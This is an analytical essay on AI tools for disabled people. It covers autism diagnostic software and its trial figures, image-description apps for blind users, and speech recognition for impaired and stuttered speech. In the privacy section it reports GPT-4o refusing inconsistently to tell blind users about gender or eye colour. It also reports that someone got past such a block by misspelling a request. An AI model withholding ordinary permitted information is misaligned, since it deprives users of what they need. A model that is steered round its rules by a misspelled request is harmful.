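Canvas Dx, made by the Californian company Cognoa, is for children between 18 months and six years old. A parent answers questions on a phone and uploads two short home videos, and a doctor answers separate questions. Trained analysts, rather than the software, watch the videos and fill in a questionnaire about what they see, such as eye contact, facial expressions, pretend play and repetitive movements. The model combines the 64 answers and returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate". The model was developed from clinicians' own instruments. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that Cognoa's early research found seven of the 93 items in a standard diagnostic interview were enough to classify autism with 99.9% accuracy.

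The main evidence for the product comes from Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*. One of the researchers, Sharief Taraman, was Cognoa's chief executive by 2025. The team tested the device on 425 children in six states whose parents or doctors were already worried about their development. A specialist diagnosed each child, a second specialist reviewed the case, and a third settled any disagreement.

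| Specialists' diagnosis | Positive | Indeterminate | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 63 | 58 | 1 | 122 |
| Another developmental or behavioural condition | 15 | 206 | 42 | 263 |
| Neither | 0 | 26 | 14 | 40 |

The software gave a definite answer for only 135 children, or 32%. It agreed with the specialists on 63 of the 64 autistic children in this group (98.4% sensitivity) and 56 of the 71 others (78.9% specificity). The high sensitivity excludes nearly half of the autistic children in the study, who got no answer. Children with several conditions were especially likely to get no answer, including 79 of the 106 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

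Returning no answer for an unusual child is roughly what Trewin recommended for outliers, and it is much better than guessing. The children who are hardest to diagnose then stay on the specialist's waiting list, although the list should be shorter if other children can leave it.

Cognoa has since changed the thresholds, and more children now get an answer. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of authorised products, reports that 63% of 254 children got one in ordinary use. Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, tried the product at a children's hospital in Washington, DC, where 22 of 28 children got a definite answer and the specialist agreed with 20 of these. The sample is small, and only five of the 22 were not autistic, so the study gives little evidence about false alarms. In a clearance letter, the US Food and Drug Administration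 (FDA) (2025) allowed Cognoa to retrain the model and adjust its thresholds under an agreed plan, without a new application each time. The company can therefore make the kind of repair that fairness researchers recommend.

The other product, EarliPoint, tracks a child's eyes while she watches videos of social scenes. Its scores usually fall between −30 and 30. A score of zero or below counts as consistent with autism, a score above 3 as not consistent, and anything in between as borderline. In March 2026 the FDA extended EarliPoint's use from toddlers up to 30 months old to children up to seven. The agency's summary, which Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026) reproduces, gives a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 81.3%.

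These figures leave out 252 of the 1,064 children in the trials because the specialists were unsure of their diagnoses, and another 136 because their scores were borderline. If the borderline scores count as negative, sensitivity falls to 69.0% and specificity rises to 84.9%. It makes sense not to grade software against a diagnosis the specialist doubts, but a second opinion would be most useful for the children with those uncertain diagnoses.

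The FDA authorised both products as aids to a clinician, who still makes the diagnosis. Researchers are working on other signals. Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) describes a tool that identifies autism in children who also have ADHD, the group that Canvas Dx mostly left without an answer. *How AI could make autism screening more accessible* (Pappas, 2026) reports on a University of Pennsylvania system that scores how well children imitate movements in a video.

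### Errors in the labels

Suppose clinicians recognise 90 of 100 autistic boys but only 60 of 100 autistic girls, and a model learns to reproduce their decisions perfectly. The model will miss four times as many autistic girls as boys, but an auditor who compares it with the clinicians' labels will find a sensitivity of 100% for both sexes and no errors to equalise. Adding thousands more girls to the training data would not help if the same clinicians labelled them, because the clinicians would miss about 40% of the autistic ones too.

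More varied data would correct a different fault. A model trained on few autistic girls may miss even those whom a clinician would diagnose. Megerian and colleagues found no significant differences by sex, race, income or parents' education, but they acknowledge that the study was too small to test for them. Canvas Dx identified 12 of the 13 autistic girls who got a definite answer, which is compatible with a true sensitivity from 64% to nearly 100%. The study also excluded families who did not speak English. Larger samples and translated questionnaires would be worthwhile, and developers know how to provide them.

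Even a larger sample could leave some results impossible to interpret. Among the children who got a definite answer from the software and whom specialists judged not to be autistic, it gave a positive result to eight of the 32 girls and seven of the 39 boys. This gap could easily be chance. But if it persisted in a bigger trial, it might mean that the software wrongly flagged too many girls, or that it correctly flagged autistic girls whom the specialists had missed. The trial could not distinguish these explanations, because it treated the specialists' final diagnosis as correct. In five of the 15 "false positives", one of the specialists had thought the child was autistic.

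It is hard to say how many autistic girls clinicians miss. In *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) found that in 16 areas of the United States in 2022, autism was 3.4 times as common in the records of eight-year-old boys as in those of girls. But the gap narrows with age. Caroline Fyfe and colleagues followed 2.76 million children born in Sweden between 1985 and 2020 (HealthDay, *male to female ratio for autism has decreased over time*, 2026). By 2022, the ratio of males to females diagnosed by age 20 was 1.2, according to Medical Dialogues' *Autism Diagnosis Rates Nearly Equal Between Males and Females by Early Adulthood*. This suggests that many autistic women went undiagnosed as girls.

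Another possibility is that clinicians now diagnose autism more broadly. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010*, which covers Britain and Sweden, reports that about 4% of people aged 16 to 20 now have a diagnosis, while surveys of the whole population find autism in about 1%. In estimates based on such surveys, the ratio is about 3.5 males to each female. Clinicians probably miss girls, but nobody knows the right ratio, so developers have no agreed target.

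In the United States, white children no longer have the highest recorded rates of autism, as they did before 2016. By 2022 the rate was 27.7 per 1,000 among white eight-year-olds, compared with 33.0 among Hispanic, 36.6 among Black and 38.2 among Asian or Pacific Islander children. Bennett and Keyes cited evidence that clinicians underdiagnosed children from ethnic minorities, but that familiar account is now out of date, at least in the United States.

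These totals may still conceal a problem. Among autistic children whose cognitive ability was on record, 52.8% of Black children and 32.7% of white children had an intellectual disability. If those children were typical, the rates work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 children aged eight | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic, with intellectual disability | 19.3 | 9.1 |
| Autistic, without intellectual disability | 17.3 | 18.6 |

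The first row accounts for all of the higher rate among Black children. One explanation is that clinicians still overlook some Black autistic children who have no intellectual disability, though biased intelligence tests could produce the same pattern. A model trained on these records could find many Black autistic children and still learn a distorted picture of their traits.

Developers could improve the labels by following children into adulthood and correcting the records of those who are diagnosed later. Megerian and colleagues planned a study that would check some diagnoses over time. This technical fix would address the right fault, but slowly, and it would not help a girl whom nobody thinks to test. Both products are for children who have already worried a parent or a professional. *Is Oxidative Stress a Shared Mechanism Linking Autism Regression, Late Diagnosis* cites Epic Research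 figures showing that the median age of diagnosis for American girls is about eight, which is too old for either product.

### Who decides who is autistic

Bennett and Keyes accept that more varied data might lead to fairer diagnoses, but they object to the power to diagnose. On the medical model, a person is autistic when a professional says so. Bennett and Keyes argue that software adds technical authority to this medical authority, so that what patients say about themselves counts for even less. They add that researchers have found little validity in the diagnostic instruments the software imitates.

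The last point is partly right. In the Canvas Dx trial the second specialist agreed with the first on 79% of children. Two people who each diagnosed 29% of the children at random, which was the share with autism in the study, would agree on about 59%:

0.29 × 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.59

The specialists' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On this evidence, autism is not an arbitrary label, but a model trained to match such judgements inherits a good deal of disagreement. Even perfect agreement would not show that the judgements were valid, since two specialists can share a mistaken idea of what autistic girls are like.

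*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about authority. In the study, 21 clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real case histories, two of them with software that underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers deliberately included cases that the software got wrong. Accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while confidence was somewhat higher with the software. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were still right two-thirds of the time and trainees were never right. The percentages imply that trainees made only about four such decisions, so their result is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Bennett and Keyes feared.

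It also complicates their argument, because the trainees gave up authority to the software and gained none. Canvas Dx would instead shift some control over diagnosis from specialists to family doctors and general paediatricians, who diagnose only about 1% of autistic patients in the United States and could diagnose more with the product. Families would still need a doctor's agreement.

Many autistic people want that agreement. In Britain and Sweden, women now receive new adult diagnoses at a higher rate than men, and adults often seek an assessment themselves. In BMJ Group's *Study raises questions around why female individuals are diagnosed later than males* (2026), a patient advocate complains that autistic women get psychiatric diagnoses, such as personality disorders, while they wait for the right one. She wants clinicians to treat them as "just as autistic as their male counterparts".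 Bennett and Keyes could reply that people seek a diagnosis because nobody will believe or support them without one. That may be true, but until it changes, making diagnosis harder to get would hurt the people they want to protect.

A more radical answer would be to offer support according to what a child needs, whatever the diagnosis. Tang and colleagues report that clinicians increasingly favour such approaches. Megerian and colleagues inadvertently strengthen the case when they defend the 15 false positives by arguing that all these children had other conditions and might benefit from similar early help. If so, it is not obvious why the help should wait for a diagnosis of autism.

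### Whether an earlier diagnosis helps

Families were waiting more than a year for an autism assessment at the hospital where Resnik and colleagues tested Canvas Dx. American children with a recorded diagnosis first received it at a median age of 47 months, although specialists can often recognise autism at 18 months. While they wait, families may have no explanation for their child's difficulties and no access to services that require a diagnosis. An accurate tool that takes a parent and a doctor less than half an hour to use would clearly be of some help.

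It is less clear that the child does better as a result. Megerian and colleagues cite studies that link earlier intervention to better communication, cognitive and everyday skills, and the FDA called early diagnosis and treatment "essential" when it first authorised the product. But the trials of both products measured agreement with specialists, which can't show whether a diagnosis improved anyone's life. A direct test would be to offer faster assessment to randomly chosen families and compare their children with those of other families several years later. Bennett and Keyes say that earlier diagnosis may do harm, but their evidence is no stronger, as they cite a single book chapter and give no figures.

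Much of the disagreement is about what follows a diagnosis. Resnik and colleagues want children diagnosed in time for "intensive behavioral intervention", which they say contributes to the best long-term outcomes. Bennett and Keyes warn that the label has led to harmful therapies meant to change autistic children's behaviour. Both sides therefore expect early diagnosis to bring early treatment, and their view of early diagnosis depends on their view of the treatment. Treating all kinds of help as one makes the disagreement harder to settle, since a child could benefit from a way to communicate without speech but suffer from being made to sit still.

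Bennett and Keyes's most severe claim is that associations between autism, incapacity and cost have led to the murder of autistic children as "mercy killings". They quote the scholar Mitzi Waltz's phrase "autism = death" and conclude that if designers ignore how society treats autistic people, a system that labels people autistic "might well be considered death too". The references they give for the killings are to an article on a virtual-reality cane and a web page about a Microsoft app, presumably because of a numbering error.

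Even with the right references, the killings would be weak evidence that diagnosis endangers autistic children. A parent who kills an autistic child has usually lived with the child's behaviour for years, and might have felt the same despair or contempt without a diagnosis. To show that a diagnosis adds to the danger, a study would have to compare diagnosed children with similar undiagnosed children. A diagnosis might also protect a child by bringing the family help. The killings would be a reason to fight the belief that autistic lives are not worth living, but they are not evidence that software for diagnosing autism kills anyone.

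Autistic people have had little say in the evidence so far. Resnik and colleagues surveyed four clinicians and 15 caregivers, who mostly liked the product. They did not survey autistic adults, who might have had views on how an early diagnosis had affected them. According to Tang and colleagues, the neurodiversity movement, which regards autism as a natural variation, wants autistic people to help researchers interpret autistic experience and decide what support is needed. It also regards repetitive movements, which count towards a diagnosis, as a way of communicating. But the movement can't speak for all autistic people. About 40% of American autistic eight-year-olds with data on intellectual ability have an intellectual disability, and people like them may find it hardest to make their views known.

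### Training autistic people to act otherwise

Some systems go beyond detecting autistic behaviour and try to change it. Reviews that Tang and colleagues cite found that technology for autistic and other neurodivergent people often aims to bring their behaviour closer to everyone else's, for instance by teaching them to maintain eye contact or regulate their attention. Researchers have recently begun to use generative AI for such training as well as for diagnosis. (Chatbots also tend to assume that autistic people have social difficulties.)

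Suppose a program for autistic children uses a camera to estimate where a child is looking, and awards points when she looks at a face on the screen or smiles at the right moment. Its developers find that the camera tracks dark eyes less accurately, so they collect more data and close the gap. The program now trains every group of children equally well. The developers could not learn from an error rate whether the children ought to be learning this, because they decided what counted as an error when they chose to reward eye contact.

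Some autistic people may still want the training. An adult with a job interview next week might reasonably practise eye contact rather than wait for interviewers to stop judging candidates on it. A four-year-old whose parents and therapist chose the goal is in a different position, particularly if looking at faces is uncomfortable for her or makes it harder to listen. Developers could ask autistic adults which skills were worth learning, let users turn off any goal, and measure distress as well as eye contact.

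The training could also defeat the purpose of the detection software. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* suggests that clinicians may be getting better at recognising autistic women who mask, or hide, their autism. A girl who has learned to make eye contact and smile on cue may need as much support as before, but a clinician, or a model trained on clinicians' labels, will be less likely to detect her autism.

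Tang and colleagues want developers to support autistic ways of communicating instead, and suggest using generative AI to help people identify and manage sensitivity to things such as noise or light. Such a program might show that a child stops answering questions whenever the classroom gets loud. Her teacher could then find her a quieter room, and she would not have to behave any differently.

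## AI that describes the world to blind people

Bennett and Keyes's other example is software that helps blind people find out what is around them. A blind woman points her phone's camera at something, and a model describes it. She uses the software herself, whereas software that detects autism examines disabled people, usually at someone else's request. Early apps for blind people named objects and read out printed text. Newer ones use vision-language models, which accept a picture together with a question and answer in words, so she can ask about a photograph in everyday language.

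### How people use the apps and check the answers

Popular apps include Seeing AI, from Microsoft, and Be My AI, from Be My Eyes, a service that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Suppose the woman wants to know how long to heat a frozen meal. She photographs the box, the app sends the picture to a model, and her phone reads the model's description aloud. If the description only mentions a lasagne, she asks for the cooking time, and the app sends the model her question along with the picture and the conversation so far. If the instructions are on the back of the box, she has to turn it over and take another photo.

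For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues built an app like this on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024. One man dropped his earphones and asked the app whether it could see them on the ground. An athlete on a treadmill used it to check that her guide dog was still nearby, and a potter asked how his clay sculptures would look to a sighted person. Learning who is in a room is harder because companies often block their models from identifying people. A user may hear that two women are sitting at a table but not that one of them is her sister.

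Blind users can't check an app's description by looking at what is in front of the camera. According to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), they learn which mistakes an app tends to make and notice details that don't fit their surroundings. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, found that they also use their other senses or ask someone sighted. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports that they may search the web or put the same question to several models. Whether they check depends partly on the stakes and on how believable the answer is. Believability is not much help with a medicine label, because a misread dose of 200 mg sounds as plausible as the correct 100 mg.

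Asking several models works better, but they can make the same mistake. If two models each misread one label in ten and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about the same label only one time in a hundred. But if glare on the bottle hides a digit, both are likely to get it wrong. Agreement between models is therefore only weak reassurance, though disagreement is a good warning. Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) includes an interview with a woman who photographed her pregnancy test with an AI app, which told her several times that it was positive. She took more pictures, the app said it was negative, and she was relieved. The last answer may have been right, but she had no more reason to believe it than the earlier ones.

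People catch mistakes most easily when they already know something about the subject. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) point out in *More Than Just Access* that a blind person often asks AI because she has no other way to find out, so checking the answer is hardest when she most needs to.

### What the models fail to recognise

Blind people's photographs are more often blurred, dark or badly framed than sighted people's, and they show things that other people don't own. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) measured how this affected CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Developers have built CLIP into many other systems. Across 25 versions of CLIP, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on blind people's images than on images from the web. A blind person may not know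 that the light is off, and poor lighting alone cut accuracy by 23 points in one set of videos.

The researchers also compared everyday objects with "disability objects", meaning those that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille devices. CLIP had to pick the right object out of 20, first with no example pictures and then with five of each object.

| Accuracy | Alone, no examples | Alone, five examples | In clutter, no examples | In clutter, five examples |
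|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 58.9% | 88.3% | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| Disability objects | 41.8% | 86.2% | 25.8% | 54.5% |
| Gap (points) | 17.1 | 2.1 | 25.1 | 14.6 |

These results bear on the earlier dispute about whether more data helps outliers. Versions of CLIP trained on more pictures from the web were more accurate overall, but the gap between everyday and disability objects stayed about the same, as Whittaker and colleagues would have predicted. In the captions of three large training sets, disability objects came up 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones. Five well-chosen pictures nearly closed the gap when the object was on its own. They helped less when the object was surrounded by clutter, and going up to 40 examples did not close the remaining gap.

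The videos in this comparison came from ORBIT, a dataset of 3,822 phone videos in which 67 blind and low-vision people filmed 486 of their own objects. *ORBIT* (2021) presents the dataset as a way to encourage research on learning from a few examples of messy, realistic video, and to make "teachable" object recognisers possible. A user films her keys a few times and names them, and the app can then tell them from her flatmate's. This partly answers the objection that developers can only collect data on things they have thought of, because the user decides what the app should learn. It also gives her more work, which is Tang and colleagues' complaint about personalised systems. Filming a few clips of a Braille note-taker is probably worth the effort, but few people would want to film everything they own.

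ORBIT also made the gap visible, since popular benchmarks left out assistive objects. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, used its videos to test seven openly available models, which recognised 52–70% of everyday objects but only 21–44% of assistive ones. One model mistook a liquid level indicator, which warns a blind person that her cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup. The models did even worse when the researchers asked about things the video didn't show, and the best model correctly said so about 18% of the time. When the researchers told the models to admit uncertainty, some barely improved and others began to hedge on questions they could have answered.

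*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 761 videos. Blind people recorded or shared 530 of these, and trained annotators acted out the rest. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 28.8 out of 100. It scored 62.9 for answering questions, 51.7 for guiding someone through a task and 21.9 for unprompted warnings about things like steps and obstacles. The warning score depends on both timing and content, so 21.9 does not mean that GPT-5 missed four hazards in five. GPT-5 also graded the question-answering and guidance tasks, including its own answers. Companies have released much stronger models since, so these scores are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to what the best apps can do now.

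Some of the failures had little to do with recognition. When a user wanted help finding an object, a model might tell him to pick it up, as if he could see where it was. More accurate recognition would not correct this. Liu and colleagues recommend training on data that centres on blind people, which might correct it.

In everyday use, GPT-4o described photographs much more accurately than it answered questions about them. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found no errors in 91.8% of its opening descriptions. But of the 549 follow-up questions that a photograph contained enough information to answer, it answered 311 (56.6%) fully correctly and 122 (22.2%) with partly or wholly false information. It gave no relevant answer to 81, so about 26% of the answers it did give were at least partly false. It did even worse at reading text. Its mistakes included wrong cooking times, addresses and doses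 of medicine.

One likely reason for the difference is that the model can limit a description to what is obvious, whereas the user decides what a follow-up question is about. The app was therefore least reliable when a blind person wanted specific information, and an average over all its output would hide this.

### Who does the judging

Bennett and Keyes accept that better data can close some gaps. They cite research showing that object recognition often failed on household items from poor or non-Western homes, and more varied pictures would presumably help. Their main objections would remain even if recognition were perfect.

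A blind person using a white cane can feel that something is in front of her, and she works out what it is. With computer vision, Bennett and Keyes argue, an expensive and opaque commercial system does more of that interpretation, and people tend to defer to technology even when they have evidence against it. They also think that such tools favour sight over the other senses. Researchers praise what blind people learn through touch and hearing, but put less effort into technology that builds on it. Finally, helping blind people is an attractive reason to develop cameras that recognise faces, but police can use these cameras too, and anyone who objects may be shamed for standing in disabled people's way.

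Some evidence supports the worry about judgement. Participants in the diary study rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average, although more than a fifth of its answers to their follow-up questions contained false information. Low ratings usually followed an error that someone had noticed. For example, when one man asked about mould on his cheese, the app reported none, but a friend saw some. High ratings may partly reflect errors that nobody noticed. One woman gradually stopped checking the app's answers because they kept being right.

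Other blind people describe themselves as much more careful. The 19 whom Dey and colleagues interviewed were generally sceptical of AI output and preferred to ask a person financial, medical and navigation questions. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites earlier research that found a similar attitude. These accounts don't quite match what the diary participants did. The researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based on the app alone, but they still used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and look for allergens. Some may have checked the answers elsewhere.

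Sharma and colleagues' interviews suggest why people take such questions to an app. A mistake does the most harm with medical and financial papers, but these are also the papers people least want to show to someone else. A woman who used AI to understand her mammogram report would otherwise have asked her sister to ask her brother-in-law. Another participant wouldn't show tax documents to a volunteer, and didn't want to wake her family at night. She trusted AI less than her family but more than the volunteers.

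These examples also complicate the comparison with a white cane. When a blind person would otherwise ask a sighted helper, the app replaces the helper's judgement rather than the blind person's. Before AI, one woman sent photographs of herself to her mother or a friend, who would tell her if there was a bra hanging in the background. Human descriptions are selective too. Tang and colleagues note that a vehicle expert and a designer will describe the same car differently. They also report that the DeafBlind writer John Lee Clark preferred an openly opinionated interpreter to "accurate" descriptions, because he could work out what was happening through the interpreter's point of view.

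Unlike an app, a relative can say that she isn't sure, look again, and answer for her mistakes. Developers could build in some of this. Dey and colleagues want apps to announce low confidence and failures aloud, and to offer a more cautious mode for medical or financial questions. Tang and colleagues suggest giving users descriptions from people with different kinds of expertise. Either change would let users judge more for themselves, which equalising error rates would not do. But announcing confidence is only useful if the confidence is accurate, and Karamolegkou and colleagues' results show that developers can't get accurate confidence just by asking the model for it.

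The complaint about sight is also partly right. Massiceti and colleagues found that CLIP was seven points more accurate when they described objects by colour than by material, although blind people commonly describe things by how they feel. Tang and colleagues add that many navigation systems treat objects as obstacles and send people through the widest open space. Blind people often use those objects to tell where they are, so the emptiest route can be the worst one. Developers would not learn this by improving obstacle detection.

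Visual descriptions can still be useful. A man in the diary study photographed the buttons above his aeroplane seat, which he couldn't tell apart by touch, and asked what order they were in. Tactile buttons would have been better, and an app that reads the buttons is a little like the wheelchair that climbs steps, but a passenger can't change the buttons himself. The app's answer was inaccurate, yet he still thought this kind of information could be life-changing. The potter wanted to know how his work looked, which he couldn't have learned by touching it.

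### Privacy and descriptions of people

Apps that let blind users keep a pregnancy test private from their families may still reveal it to a company. Participants in both interview studies knew this. One told Dey and colleagues about being wary of photographing cards at first, but said that "convenience kind of wins". Others split documents into several uploads, or deleted them straight afterwards. A man whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed would not let an AI app process photographs from an expensive restaurant, because he feared that someone might use them to take away his disability benefits. His fear shows that surveillance is a concern for blind users as well as for the people they photograph.

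Engineers can do a good deal to protect privacy. Sharma and colleagues' participants wanted apps to process pictures on the phone and keep no copies. Dey and colleagues want binding minimum rules on privacy and accessibility, since users don't want to investigate every company themselves. Such measures would not settle Bennett and Keyes's point about the police, that sympathetic uses make a technology respectable, and interviews with users can't test it. But identifying a stranger, unlike reading a label, requires a database of faces, so a legislature could ban apps from identifying strangers without restricting label reading.

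It is harder to decide how much AI should say when describing people. A participant in Sharma and colleagues' study complained that apps were so cautious about sensitive language that they left out skin tone and gender, which sighted people take for granted. In the diary study, GPT-4o repeatedly refused to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, but described two other participants' own appearance to them. It withheld an address from one man and read out another's salary letter in full. Someone got round a block by misspelling a request. Such inconsistent restrictions protect bystanders poorly and still deprive blind people of information.

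*Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) summarises research finding that blind people often want to know the gender of people in images. Their interest in other details depends on the setting; hair colour, for example, matters on a dating site. But a model can only guess someone's gender or race from how they look, and if it guesses wrongly, a blind user may repeat the mistake to the person described. Describing a beard or a headscarf instead would avoid some of these mistakes. One diary participant suggested that the app should give its best estimate and say it was unsure.

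A model can detect a wheelchair in an image but not most diagnoses, and mentioning disability may introduce stereotypes. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test for this. The researchers ask a model to describe a person, then ask again after adding that the person may have a particular disability. Another model looks for stereotypes that appear only in the second description. The researchers also try instructing the model to stay factual and avoid assumptions. The test is a useful check on what a model adds, but blind users would still need to say what they want it to include.

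### What refusal would cost

Bennett and Keyes acknowledge that assistive technology has improved some disabled people's lives, and they don't tell blind people to give up these apps. But they do say that justice may require withholding a system. If developers withheld image description until companies were accountable and society no longer favoured sight, the woman with the pregnancy test would have to show it to someone to learn the result.

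Human help could replace some of what she lost, though some people would prefer not to ask anyone. Aira, a service whose professional agents sign confidentiality agreements, suits sensitive documents better than a volunteer does, but it limits free calls. Governments should probably pay for more of them, since a trained person can ask what the caller needs and admit to being unsure.

The Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people* profiles Maitreya Shah, a blind lawyer who argues that work on AI fairness neglects disabled people's rights and experience. He still uses both Be My AI and Seeing AI, and says that blind people were very involved in developing and testing them. But he objects that disabled people are too often absent from high-level decisions about technology meant for them, and he wants them to decide for themselves what is good for them.

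Most of the evidence of benefit comes from people who already used the apps, because the diary study and both sets of interviews recruited them. This left out anyone who had tried the apps and given up, or who couldn't afford a smartphone. Even among users, one participant in Dey and colleagues' study could hear an answer through a screen reader but couldn't find it on the page to copy it, and one in Sharma and colleagues' study found some AI tools for blind people too expensive. Karamolegkou and colleagues recruited more broadly, asking 106 people with visual impairments whether they used AI for visual assistance or would consider it. Of these, 87% said yes, 9% said no and the rest were unsure. The researchers found respondents through a website for paid online studies, whose members are presumably more comfortable with computers than most people. Still, refusing AI on blind people's behalf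 would go against what most of these respondents wanted.

A better reason for caution is that other people may stop providing accessible formats once the apps exist. A bank might stop sending Braille statements because its customers can photograph the printed ones. A blind customer would then have to trust a model with her account number and hope that it read the balance correctly. The remedy is to make the bank keep sending Braille, which would also help customers who like the app.

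## Speech recognition and sign language systems

Speech recognition software turns speech into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption meetings and control smart speakers and phone menus. It is probably the strongest case for technical fixes, because researchers can count its mistakes, and training it on disabled people's speech has roughly halved them.

More than 1% of people stutter. They may involuntarily repeat or stretch sounds, or get stuck on a word, which is called a block. People with dysarthria have trouble controlling the muscles they use to speak, often because of cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites studies in which speech recognisers often got more than 30% of words wrong for people with moderate dysarthria and more than 60% for people with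 severe dysarthria. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu, 2024) cites research that found popular recognisers also do far worse on the speech of Deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

### Counting the errors

The usual measure is word error rate (WER), which compares the software's transcript with a reference transcript that a person has prepared:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference transcript. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

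With stuttered speech, somebody first has to decide what the reference should contain. In a podcast clip transcribed by Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, the speaker says "when when are you guys getting". A verbatim reference keeps the repeated word and has six words. A semantic reference drops it and has five. Suppose three programs transcribe the clip:

| Output | WER, verbatim reference | WER, semantic reference |
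|---|---|---|
| when are you guys getting | 1/6 = 17% | 0% |
| when when are you guys getting | 0% | 1/5 = 20% |
| when are you guys eating | 2/6 = 33% | 1/5 = 20% |

By the semantic reference, the program that wrote down exactly what the speaker said is as bad as the one that misheard the verb.

WER also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, give the example of "how do you spell exercise". One program transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", which has a WER of 20%, and another as "how to spell exercise", which has a WER of 40% but is much easier to understand. They therefore added a second score for meaning, though most systems ranked in nearly the same order on both scores.

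### Training on disabled people's speech

The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. For a 2025 competition, it used 415 hours of speech from 524 people and tested the entries on speakers who were not in the training data. The best freely available recogniser that the organisers tried without extra training, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, had a word error rate (WER) of 17.8%. The winning team fine-tuned a different model (trained it further) on the project's recordings and got 8.1%, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of model.

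People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three-quarters of the speech in that competition. In the second competition, in 2026, they were only 13 of the 193 test speakers, and the organisers' baseline had a WER of 21.5%. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, reached 11.7% with a model trained on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. They also compared their model with the same model before fine-tuning, which gives a cleaner measure of what the recordings contributed. The figures are character error rates, which apply the same formula to letters instead of words:

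| Condition | New speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| ALS | 10 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.6% | 8.6% |
| All | 41 | 12.2% | 6.1% |

The groups are small, but the error rate fell in all of them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that more data cannot help outliers. The people whom recognisers understood worst also gained the most. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed them, and tested their own model on sentences that were not in its training data. Fine-tuning removed 20% of the errors for the easiest group and 41% for the hardest. The hardest group's character error rate fell from 51.9% to 30.6%, still 16 times the easiest group's rate.

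Testing mostly on sentences the model had already seen would have hidden much of this. Many participants read the same sentences, and the model did far better on familiar ones. Across all the recordings, most of which used familiar sentences, the error rate was only 16.4% for the group whose speech was hardest to recognize. Nguyen and colleagues also found that several changes made no difference on average but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers.

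Someone with very unusual speech can also train a model on just their own voice. Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy, had spent 21 years wanting a program that could understand him. His family and friends follow him easily but strangers mostly don't, and his colleague Fernando Lobo often repeats his words for them. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Condado wrote and recorded 765 passages, about three hours and 20 minutes of speech, and used them to fine-tune Whisper on a desktop computer. Lobo then wrote 100 new sentences to test the model. Fine-tuning reduced the word error rate on these sentences from 30.4% to 12.4%.

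Condado built a phone app, AVoz, that sends his speech to a computer for transcription and reads the transcript aloud in a synthetic voice about two seconds later. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to a collaborator who can't understand him. Some transcription errors, such as "I scream" for "ice cream", don't matter in conversation because they sound the same when read aloud. Condado also hears what the app says and can correct it.

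This is one experienced programmer's account of a system he built for himself. Still, the sentences were new to the model, and daily use is better evidence of usefulness than a competition score.

### Keeping or deleting the stutter

Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, tested two versions of Whisper on 2,621 three-second podcast clips. The newer version had a word error rate of about 42% on stuttered clips and 23% on fluent ones. Such short clips give the software little context, so both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The newer version transcribed stuttered speech better than the older one overall, but was worse at writing down repeated words. For example, it wrote "so just" where the older version wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just".

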